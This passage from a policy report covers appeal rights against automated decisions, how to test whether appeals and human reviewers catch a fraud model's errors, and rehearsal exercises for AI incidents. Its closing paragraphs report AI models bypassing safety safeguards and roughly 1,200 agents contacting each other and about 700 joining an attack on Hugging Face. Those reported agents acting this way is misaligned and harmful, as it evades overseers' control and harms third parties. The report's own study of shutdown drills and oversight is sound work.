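| Memo M-25-21 (US, agencies had until 3 April 2026) | People affected by federal agencies' decisions, though they can't enforce it | AI output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Yes, "when appropriate" | Waivers, small pilots, intelligence agencies and national security systems |

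The EU's top court has extended Article 22 in two rulings. In December 2023 it ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use, and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This stops the agency and the lender from each holding the other responsible for the decision. The reasoning would fit the fraud model well, because the benefits office holds every payment the model scores above a set level.

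The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a phone company that refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula was not enough. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the agency's interest against hers.

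Article 86 of the AI Act also gives a right to an explanation, even if the machine didn't decide alone. An affected person is entitled to learn the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The right originally applied from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the later postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so a claimant could argue that the right already exists. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a deployer could reply that no system has that status yet. It would be safer not to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

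The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule remains for decisions that use special category data, according to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Such data includes health records, so the stricter rule would cover many disability claims. Organisations must also have a complaints procedure from 19 June 2026, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

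The Platform Work Directive is the strongest of the seven rules for the people it protects. A platform must give written reasons by the day a suspension or account closure takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation, and must change the system or stop using it if necessary to prevent a repeat. No other rule in the table links an individual appeal so directly to fixing the system. Workers get these rights through national law, though, so in a country that missed the December deadline they generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

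### Colorado, California and the federal memo

Colorado's law applies more broadly than Article 22. It covers a system if the output is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the result, so a company can't avoid the law by adding a person who approves everything. The right to review is weaker, because a company can refuse if review would not be commercially reasonable. Under rules the state adopted on 19 November, the factors for deciding this include the possible harm to the consumer, the cost of review and whether qualified staff are available, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The company has to support a refusal with specific evidence.

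It is not yet clear when Colorado will enforce these requirements. Grok's developer, xAI, has sued, and a court order bars the Attorney General from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to file that motion, which would make the deadline about 17 December. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

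Colorado's statute covers decisions about public benefits, but the state's law department takes the view that it does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The statute also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technologies. A Denver benefits office with a faulty fraud model would therefore probably fall outside the law for both reasons.

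California's regulations start on the same day, but they apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), and only where software replaces or nearly replaces human judgement. Consumers can generally opt out of such a decision beforehand, but a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the result. The appeal is more useful than the opt-out to someone who learns about the system only after it has gone wrong.

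*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. This category includes AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions about access to government services. AI that detects fraud in those services is presumed to be high-impact. Having a person oversee the decision doesn't by itself exempt a system.

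Agencies must give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". They can adapt an existing appeals process and should avoid unnecessarily burdening the person appealing. They must also test each system, monitor it after launch, train its operators and include a fail-safe where practicable. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet the minimum practices unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver, finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary where the law allows. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel agency, gives hiring managers the same choice between the minimum practices and a waiver.

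The memo creates no rights for the public, so if an agency refuses someone a review, that person would have to rely on another law. The memo also excludes software that follows only rules written by people. An agency that flagged claims with a hand-written formula would not have to offer a review under the memo, however many people the formula harmed.

### The case against broad appeal rights

Businesses object first to the volume of review requests. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told Colorado's rule-writers that every notice brings a right to request human review. If routine matters trigger notices at the same rate as dismissals, it argued, staff will spend their time on trivial cases and have less for people with serious ones. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf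 of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no estimate of what the rules would cost. He asked for a delay of at least a year or, failing that, staged deadlines, and he put human review among the duties that should come first.

The objection about volume holds only for small decisions. At $40 an hour, a 45-minute review costs $30. If a wrong hold does $500 of harm, reviews pay for themselves when more than 6 percent of appeals succeed (30 ÷ 500). If the dispute is over a $5 difference in price, a review always costs more than the harm it could correct. A threshold based on the stakes makes sense, and Colorado's law already excludes low-stakes and routine decisions. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, objects that the law exempts too many organisations and doesn't let individuals sue.

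Appeals can also delay other people's cases. The benefits office needs 15 hours for 20 appeals, which is enough time to check 100 new claims by hand. If the same caseworkers do both jobs, honest claimants who never appealed will wait longer. But the number of appeals depends partly on how many mistakes the office makes, so a reviewer who reports a cause shared by several mistakes can reduce next month's appeals.

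Explaining a decision can also help fraudsters evade detection, since one who learns that the model looks for irregular hours can report regular ones. Colorado's law therefore excuses companies from disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud prevention programmes. The office can usually avoid the problem by telling claimants which of their own facts looked wrong, without publishing the model's thresholds. If even that would reveal too much, a reviewer can examine the secret part for the claimant, much as the EU court's 2025 ruling lets a judge examine a trade secret.

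The hardest objection is that human reviewers may be worse than the model. If reviewers judge correctly 80 percent of the time, 20 percent of appealed cases will end wrongly whatever the model did. Review then reduces errors only if the model got more than 20 percent of those cases wrong. In 100 appeals, review would cut the number of wrong decisions to 20 if the model had made 30, but would double it to 20 if the model had made 10.

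That calculation assumes the reviewer has only the information the model had. A good appeal adds new evidence, such as a payslip, a doctor's letter or an employer's admission that it reported the wrong hours. Reviewers should be much more accurate with that evidence, which is another argument for giving claimants specific reasons. Wrongly refusing a claim can also do more harm than wrongly paying one, since the office can recover some of a wrong payment but can't undo an eviction. The objection is strong when an appeal brings no new facts and the reviewer has only the model's information.

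## Testing whether appeals correct wrong outcomes

The benefits office can test its reviewers by sending them cases whose right answers it already knows. It can test the rest of the appeals process the same way, from the letter telling a claimant about a hold to the correction of other people's claims.

### Trial appeals

Suppose the office invents 30 claimants whose bank accounts it controls. It holds 20 of their payments for reasons it knows are wrong, such as an employer's report that counts one month's hours twice. It holds the other ten correctly, to catch any reviewer who releases every payment. Testers then appeal by phone, on paper, online and through a welfare adviser, and the reviewers don't know which cases are tests. Some testers send a clear payslip and others send only a muddled account, as real claimants do.

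A controller records the date of each stage. One of the wrong holds might go like this.

| Event | Day |
|---|---|
| The office holds the payment | 0 |
| The letter arrives | 6 |
| The claimant files an appeal | 10 |
| A reviewer opens the file | 24 |
| The reviewer orders the payment's release | 25 |
| The money reaches the bank | 31 |
| The housing department deletes its copy of the fraud marker | 47 |

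The appeals team would probably report that the appeal took 15 days from filing to decision. The claimant went without the money for 31 days and looked like a suspected fraudster to the housing department for more than six weeks. The file spent 14 days waiting for a reviewer, so shortening the review would barely help.

The controller keeps watching through the next payment date. The office should also plant nine more wrong holds with the same cause as three of the appealed ones, and leave them unappealed. If the three appeals succeed and the nine holds stay in place, the office is fixing individual cases but not looking for others like them.

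Testers who work for the office know where the form is, so the office also needs to watch ordinary people try to appeal. It could recruit 20 people who resemble its claimants, including some who work nights, read English poorly or have no computer. Each gets a realistic letter about an invented claim and has to get the money released without help. Perhaps 17 understand that the office has held the payment, 12 find out how to appeal, and 8 send an appeal with the document that would win it. With only 20 people, the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 64 percent, but three people misreading the same sentence is reason enough to rewrite it.

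### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The office needs four measures, and the first three are easy to misread.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate | Appeals divided by refusals | A low rate may mean few mistakes, or a channel that people can't find |
| Overturn rate | The share of appealed decisions that reviewers change | It covers only people who appealed |
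| Time to correction | The time from the wrong decision until the person has the money and a correct record | It looks shorter if the clock starts when the person appeals |
| Share of all wrong decisions corrected | Wrong decisions put right, divided by all wrong decisions | The office has to estimate how many mistakes nobody appealed |

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. Appeals come from 8 percent of the people it wrongly refused and 1 percent of those it rightly refused. Reviewers overturn 90 percent of the wrong refusals they see and mistakenly overturn 10 percent of the right ones.

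| | Wrong refusals | Right refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Overturned on appeal | 72 | 9 | 81 |

The overturn rate is about 48 percent (81 ÷ 170), although only 10 percent of the refusals were wrong. Treating the overturn rate as the error rate would make the agency look almost five times worse than it is. But appeals corrected only 7.2 percent of the wrong refusals (72 ÷ 1,000), leaving 928 people with the wrong result.

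Perfect reviewers would raise the share of wrong refusals corrected to only 8 percent, and the overturn rate would hardly change. If the agency kept the same reviewers but got 16 percent of wrongly refused people to appeal, the share corrected would double to 14.4 percent. A clearer letter might therefore do more good than better training for reviewers.

A much better agency could have the same overturn rate. Suppose it wrongly refused only 200 people and 40 percent of them appealed. It would receive the same 80 well-founded appeals, and if it also received 90 unfounded ones, its overturn rate would again be 48 percent. But its error rate would be 2 percent, and appeals would correct 36 percent of its mistakes.

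To tell these agencies apart, someone has to re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. In the first agency, a sample of 300 would contain about 28 wrong refusals. Reviewers with the error rates above would find 25 of them but mistakenly judge 27 sound decisions to be wrong, so they would report an error rate of 17 percent instead of 9. Two people should therefore judge each sampled case separately and ask the claimant for any missing documents. The agency should correct every mistake found in the sample.

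### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. More than half of its members choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage and often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that these insurers decided 52.8 million requests for approval that year and fully or partly denied 4.1 million. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials. Appeals therefore changed about 9 percent of all denials (0.115 × 0.807) and left about 3.7 million in place.

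KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the latest figures. In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of non-urgent requests and overturned 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. The drop from 81 percent in 2024 isn't necessarily a trend, because the 2024 figures cover all insurers and include urgent requests. Insurers had to publish only percentages, so one that reports overturning 0 percent of its denials doesn't have to reveal whether anyone appealed.

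The US health department's inspector general looked more closely at care after a hospital stay, studying requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers covering 29.3 million people, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95% appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). The first three columns of figures below come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate.

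| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The share of appeals that succeeded differed greatly among the three types of care, but appeals reversed a similar share of all denials for each type. A denial also delayed care by five to six days on average, which matters to a patient waiting in hospital.

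The 95 percent overturn rate for nursing facilities cannot show how many unappealed denials were wrong, though HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) treats it as a reason to worry about them. Even if every reversal fixed a real mistake, the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from 17 percent, if every unappealed denial was right, to 99 percent, if every one was wrong.

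Insurers may also reverse denials that were reasonable on the information they had, as when a doctor leaves out a document and then sends it with the appeal. KFF points to another motive. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating, so the insurer may find it easier to give in. An earlier study by the inspector general compared denials directly with Medicare's rules and found that 13 percent should have been approved, according to WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026). That is far below any of the yearly overturn rates, but it is a better guide to how often insurers were wrong.

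### Refusals that involved AI

None of these totals separates denials that involved AI from those that did not. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth, led UnitedHealth to cut off care too early and has a 90 percent error rate. DistilINFO, a health technology site, traces that figure to denials reversed on appeal, so this is another case of confusing an overturn rate with an error rate.

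UnitedHealth Group denies liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, and notes that the court has dismissed most of the original claims and has not certified a class. NaviHealth told the reporters Ross and Herman that its tool guides families and carers and does not make coverage decisions. Better evidence may emerge, because in March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose extensive records of its AI-driven claims processes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

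Other evidence links automation to more denials. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that a UnitedHealthcare committee approved an automated model after learning that it made reviews faster and increased denials. But an increase in denials doesn't necessarily mean that more of them were wrong. The inspector general found that insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth nursing-facility denials that people appealed, but did not establish which of those denials nH Predict had influenced.

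Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, provides a clearer case. Since January 2026, its WISeR pilot has used AI to help decide requests for 13 kinds of treatment in six states. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. EFF, a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records, which show that two of the companies running it denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One request waited 83 days for an answer that CMS says should take three. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who travelled for ten hours to get one routine back injection.

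The companies earn money from denials unless an appeal reverses them. This gives them a reason to avoid careless refusals, but it may be a weak one. In 2022, people appealed 6.4 percent of traditional Medicare denials for other services and won 28.7 percent of those appeals. At those rates, a WISeR company would lose its payment on fewer than 2 percent of its denials. CMS can also cut payments for poor quality, but EFF found that the cut is only 5 to 10 percent.

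### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan did go back and count mistakes that nobody had appealed. Its unemployment software, MiDAS, began looking for fraud in October 2013. According to the court ruling in *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*, when MiDAS found a discrepancy in someone's records, it sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. Until August 2015, it could then decide the case alone.

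The state later re-examined 62,784 fraud penalties that no one had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings the software had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which an investigator had also been involved, or about 44,100 in total. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases from the same period. Even if all those appeals succeeded, they corrected about a tenth of the wrong findings (4,955 ÷ 49,060), close to the 7.2 percent in the invented example.

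The agency was reviewing its own decisions, though it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes. It said most people in the reversed cases had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The accusation of fraud was wrong in those cases, but people may still have owed some of the money.

Michigan Public (2016) reports that, according to the state's auditor, so few people appealed partly because many never heard about the accusation, and only 8 percent of the fraud findings survived an appeal. It also describes Blanche Jackson, who won her appeal but still received a demand for $4,000. A test that ended with the judge's decision would have counted her case as a success.

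The appeals also contained clues about the cause. Many of the judges' decisions mentioned a problem with the system's data, according to Government Technology. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) found that 72 percent of an early batch of reversals, from the cases with staff involvement, involved wages the agency had averaged over a quarter. Averaging would make someone who worked for six weeks and then lost their job appear to have earned wages while claiming benefits. Refunds began years later, and a court approved the $20 million settlement only in January 2024, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024).

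### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, relied on the same mistake. From 2015 the government took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, the scheme assumed an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when the person had truthfully reported none. Unless they could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before, the government claimed they owed it money.

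In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. He ruled the same way in several later cases. The government did not appeal. It accepted the rulings for the people concerned and kept averaging other people's income. Rulings at Carney's level were not public, but an appeal to the tribunal's upper level would have risked a published decision that other claimants could use.

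The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, about 32 months after Carney's first ruling. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. The appeals had worked for the people who brought them, so an audit of individual cases might have found nothing wrong.

An agency can guard against this by requiring a response whenever a tribunal rules against it for reasons that would apply to other people. A named official would have a fixed time, such as 30 days, either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone affected. The official should publish the choice so that the agency can't quietly do neither.

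### Whether reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

Experiments show that people catch some of an algorithm's errors, but the share they catch depends heavily on the algorithm. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that even untrained reviewers could spot some of the cases where face recognition software wrongly matched photographs of two different people. When the researchers made the software stricter, it produced fewer false matches, but reviewers caught a smaller share of those that remained, presumably because the two faces looked more alike. Catch rates also differed between algorithms that were about equally accurate.

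For example, reviewers might catch 70 of the 100 false matches produced at a lenient setting, but only 8 of the 20 produced at a strict one. The strict setting is still better, since it leaves 12 errors instead of 30. But an office that assumed its reviewers would still catch 70 percent would expect only 6 errors to remain. Reviewers therefore need a new test after each major update, even if the update made the model more accurate.

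Research on judges and risk scores is less consistent. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, cites one study in which people changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, and another in which judges followed a risk score 70 percent of the time. In a 2019 experiment, people who saw a score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Some judges do better than the algorithm, but others override it for reasons that may include bias, so a high override rate doesn't prove that review is good either.

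Wrong advice can also make experts' judgments worse. In a 2020 study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested different ways of helping people judge an AI that was usually, but not always, right, and concluded that giving them useful help is far from simple.

The benefits office can directly measure how much reviewers defer to the model's score. It gives ten reviewers 20 wrong holds and 20 right ones. Each reviewer sees the score for half of the cases, and the office varies which half. If the reviewers catch 80 percent of the wrong holds without the score but only 50 percent with it, seeing it is causing them to miss errors. If they also overturn fewer right holds with the score, the office has to weigh that benefit against the additional wrong holds they miss.

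*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI in software security, lists conditions for competent review and ways to check each one. Several suit appeals:

- reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's;
- they have more time than a competent person needs for the case;
- they regularly practise without the machine;
- planted errors keep them alert, and the office tracks how many they catch.

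It also warns that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't really reviewing. In the benefits office, half of all holds are wrong after the faulty update, so a reviewer who upholds 19 of every 20 would need a very good reason for overturning so few.

Asking reviewers to judge first is probably the cheapest of these changes. If it adds five minutes to each of 20 weekly appeals, it costs about $67 a week at $40 an hour, and catching one extra wrong hold every seven weeks would pay for it. However, the evidence that it would work in a benefits office is indirect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. The office could have half of its reviewers judge first for three months and compare how many planted errors each group catches.

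Planted cases should reach reviewers by the normal route. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer. If the software sends only large claims for careful review, reviewers could do well on every planted case while small claims went through unchecked.

### Reversals as an alarm

To use successful appeals as an alarm, the office has to know how many to expect when the model is working normally. Before the update, the fraud model wrongly held eight payments a week. If one in ten of the affected claimants appeals and wins, the office will see about 3.2 successful appeals in four weeks. The update adds 12 wrong holds a week, all for people with irregular hours, which raises the expected number of successful appeals to 8 in four weeks. Suppose also that people with irregular hours made one in eight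 of the successful appeals before the update. The table compares two possible alarms, assuming that appeals arrive independently.

| Alarm, over four weeks | Chance of a false alarm with a healthy model | Chance of catching the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Seven successful appeals of any kind | 4% | 69% |
| Three successful appeals about irregular hours | 1% | 89% |

Sorting the appeals by cause improves the alarm in both respects, but only if reviewers choose the cause from a short, consistent list, because "claimant provided more information" could describe almost any successful appeal. The list also needs an "other" category, and someone needs to read the appeals placed in it, since the next fault may affect a group nobody thought of.

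Three successful appeals with the same cause may justify a restriction as well as the investigation suggested earlier. If 2 percent of four-week periods contain a fault like this one, the second alarm raises the chance of a real fault to about 70 percent. Given the costs worked out earlier for the duty manager, restricting the model to advising caseworkers is worthwhile once that chance passes 15 percent. The manager can therefore restrict it that day while the quality team runs the claims through the old version.

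Successful appeals arrive late, as the 25-day wait in the trial showed, so the office should also count new appeals by cause, which gives an earlier but less reliable signal. It should match each reversal to the date of the original decision, because a burst of reversals in June might otherwise lead investigators to look for a fault in June when the update was in May. It should also find out why appeals have fallen whenever they do, because the form could have stopped working.

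Regulators can miss a high reversal rate or respond to it slowly. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of the nursing-facility denials from June 2024 that people appealed, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. The inspector general published the pattern two years later, and asked CMS to collect data on individual requests and to find out why reversal rates differ so much between insurers, from 14 to 86 percent for inpatient rehabilitation. CMS did not clearly agree or disagree. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* lists both recommendations as open, with an update due on 7 December 2026.

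The benefits office can test its alarm by arranging for three trial appeals with the same cause to succeed within a month, mixed with others that have nothing in common. The office passes if someone opens an investigation within five working days and the duty manager hears about it. In another month, three trial appeals with unrelated causes should succeed, to check that the alarm doesn't go off. As with reports planted by staff, the controller ends the test before it affects a real claim.

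The office should then test how it responds to a mock tribunal ruling, a letter saying that it may not hold a payment solely because someone's hours vary from week to week. The person who opens the letter could release the payment in that case and file the letter, so the controller waits to see whether anyone lists the other claimants whose payments the model has held for the same reason.

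## Designing and running a full exercise

The benefits office now has a test for each part of its response path: surprise phone calls, planted reports, reconstructed decisions, restrictions tried on every channel, a timed stop, a mock order and trial appeals. People face only one problem in each test, but in a real incident the duty manager might be arguing with the software company when a journalist calls, while a reviewer decides an urgent appeal without knowing that anyone suspects the model.

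A full exercise runs the whole path from start to finish, so each team works with whatever the previous team hands over. If the first report gets stuck in the complaints log, nobody investigates and the later teams are not tested. The organizers therefore need a time limit for each step. When a team misses its limit, the organizers record a failure and pass the information on themselves so that the exercise can continue.

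### Choosing a format

NIST's main guide to rehearsals, *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), is 20 years old but still useful. It distinguishes tests, which measure whether equipment works in conditions close to normal operation, from exercises, in which people respond to a simulated emergency. In a tabletop exercise, which usually lasts two to eight hours, a facilitator presents a scenario and asks people what they would do. In a functional exercise, which can last from several hours to several days, people carry out their duties in a simulated environment.

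A live exercise on a copy of the fraud model is a functional exercise. A live exercise in production also serves as a test, because staff operate the real controls. The table compares these formats with two simpler ones. The staff hours are rough estimates for the benefits office and include planning.

| Format | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Staff hours | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
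| Walk-through: staff read the plan aloud together | Missing names, old phone numbers, steps that contradict each other | Whether anyone would follow the plan | 10 | Managers mistake a tidy document for a working one |
| Tabletop | Disagreements about who decides; information that nobody has | Whether logins and controls work, or how long they take | 60 | Nobody checks a confident answer |
| Live exercise on a copy | Real times, broken controls, facts lost between teams | Faults in connections that the copy lacks | 300 | The copy can still reach a real bank or claimant |
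| Live exercise in production | Whether the real system stops and the fallback copes | Responses to faults too dangerous to create on purpose | 400, plus the fallback | Real people get paid late |
| Unannounced drill | Whether people respond when they aren't expecting anything | Most of the later steps, because it has to be short | 20 | Staff mistake the drill for a real event, or a real event for the drill |

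A tabletop exercise won't reveal that the duty manager's login has expired, because she only has to say that she would restrict the model. But it can reveal that two managers each think the other makes the decision, and it takes much less effort than a full exercise, so it should come first. Grance and colleagues recommend training people before a tabletop and holding a tabletop before a functional exercise. They also suggest that senior managers and operational staff rehearse separately before they rehearse together.

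At $40 an hour, a live exercise on a copy costs about $12,000. The faulty update does about $6,000 of harm a week, so the exercise pays for itself if it shortens one such incident by two weeks. A reduction of that size is plausible for a fault that can go unnoticed for more than a month.

*EP 1110-2-13*, a US Army Corps of Engineers pamphlet on dam safety, schedules a tabletop exercise every year and a functional exercise every four years. The functional exercise puts people under time pressure, while the tabletop lets them stop and discuss. Dams change slowly, but a software company may update a fraud model every month, so the office would do better to hold a live exercise every year and another after any major change to the model, the contract or the staff.

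NIST's 2006 guide covers rehearsals within a single organisation, but the benefits office can't repair its model without the software company. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop wanted contracts to cover incident notices, evidence and audit rights, because vendors may control the technical records. They also discussed tabletop exercises on AI agent failures. If the company refuses to take part, someone from the office can play its engineer, but the office won't learn how the real engineer would respond.

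Whatever the format, planners should decide what they want to find out before they write a scenario. A security researcher quoted in Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* warns that organisations without a clear aim end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" and have nothing to measure afterwards. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests questions that would make good aims, such as how long an organisation would need to replace every credential and when it last did so "for real rather than on paper".

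### What governments, banks and companies have rehearsed

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of the US cybersecurity agency CISA that works with private companies, held its first AI tabletop exercise in June 2024. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia responding to a simulated cyberattack on an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Amazon and Nvidia, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency, according to Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises*.

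The organisers wanted to find out what companies and governments could usefully tell each other during an AI incident, how companies respond, and where their plans are weak. Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from a typical hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). A second exercise tested a draft of such a playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It is a voluntary guide to sharing information, so it doesn't settle who inside a company may stop a system.

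In *Thoughts*, the security practitioner josephtlucas praised the first exercise but found "information sharing" too broad a problem, and wanted to know what information each party lacks. At the benefits office, a narrower exercise might test which records the quality team needs from the software company in the first hour and whether it can get them.

Both JCDC exercises dealt with security incidents, but most AI failures have no attacker. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, studied 169 incidents that the media reported between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95 percent were unintentional. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes In-Q-Tel's 60-minute role-play of such a failure, in which a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool while officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences.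 A group cannot test any controls in an hour, but it can discover that nobody knows who may overrule the tool.

Brennen also points out that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. She recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system in the meantime. An exercise can test this plan by never revealing the cause. Players who expect a quick explanation will put off the containment decision, and their scores will reflect the delay.

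*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded model, for cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. A benefits office in a dispute with its vendor faces both problems on a smaller scale.

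*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in an earlier series of RAND exercises, about a robot insurgency, also wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis began. Both reports describe what people said and wanted during a discussion, so neither gives measured response times.

Banks have gone further towards testing the fallback. In October 2026, US regulators were asking banks how they could shut down autonomous systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that by late November, banks were reviewing kill switches for their agents and testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. The account of the backup tests comes from one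 unnamed source and includes no results.

G7 finance ministers agreed on 15 October to hold tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks and to revise their manuals afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks*. OpenAI also runs preparedness exercises, according to a spokesperson's statement in NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. The NDTV article doesn't report any findings from those exercises.

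Such exercises still seem uncommon. CIO Talk Network's *Rehearsing the AI Incident* cites a 2026 survey of more than 1,800 security professionals in which 8 percent said their company regularly ran AI incident drills and nearly two-thirds said it never had. It doesn't name the survey, and it uses the figures to promote a workshop on such drills, so they are weak evidence.

### Stand-down drills for teams of agents

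Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* (November 2026) calls for a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its AI agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks that they have no remaining access and are no longer doing anything. Testing one agent at a time would not have prepared anyone for OpenAI's July incident, in which roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately were in contact with each other, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

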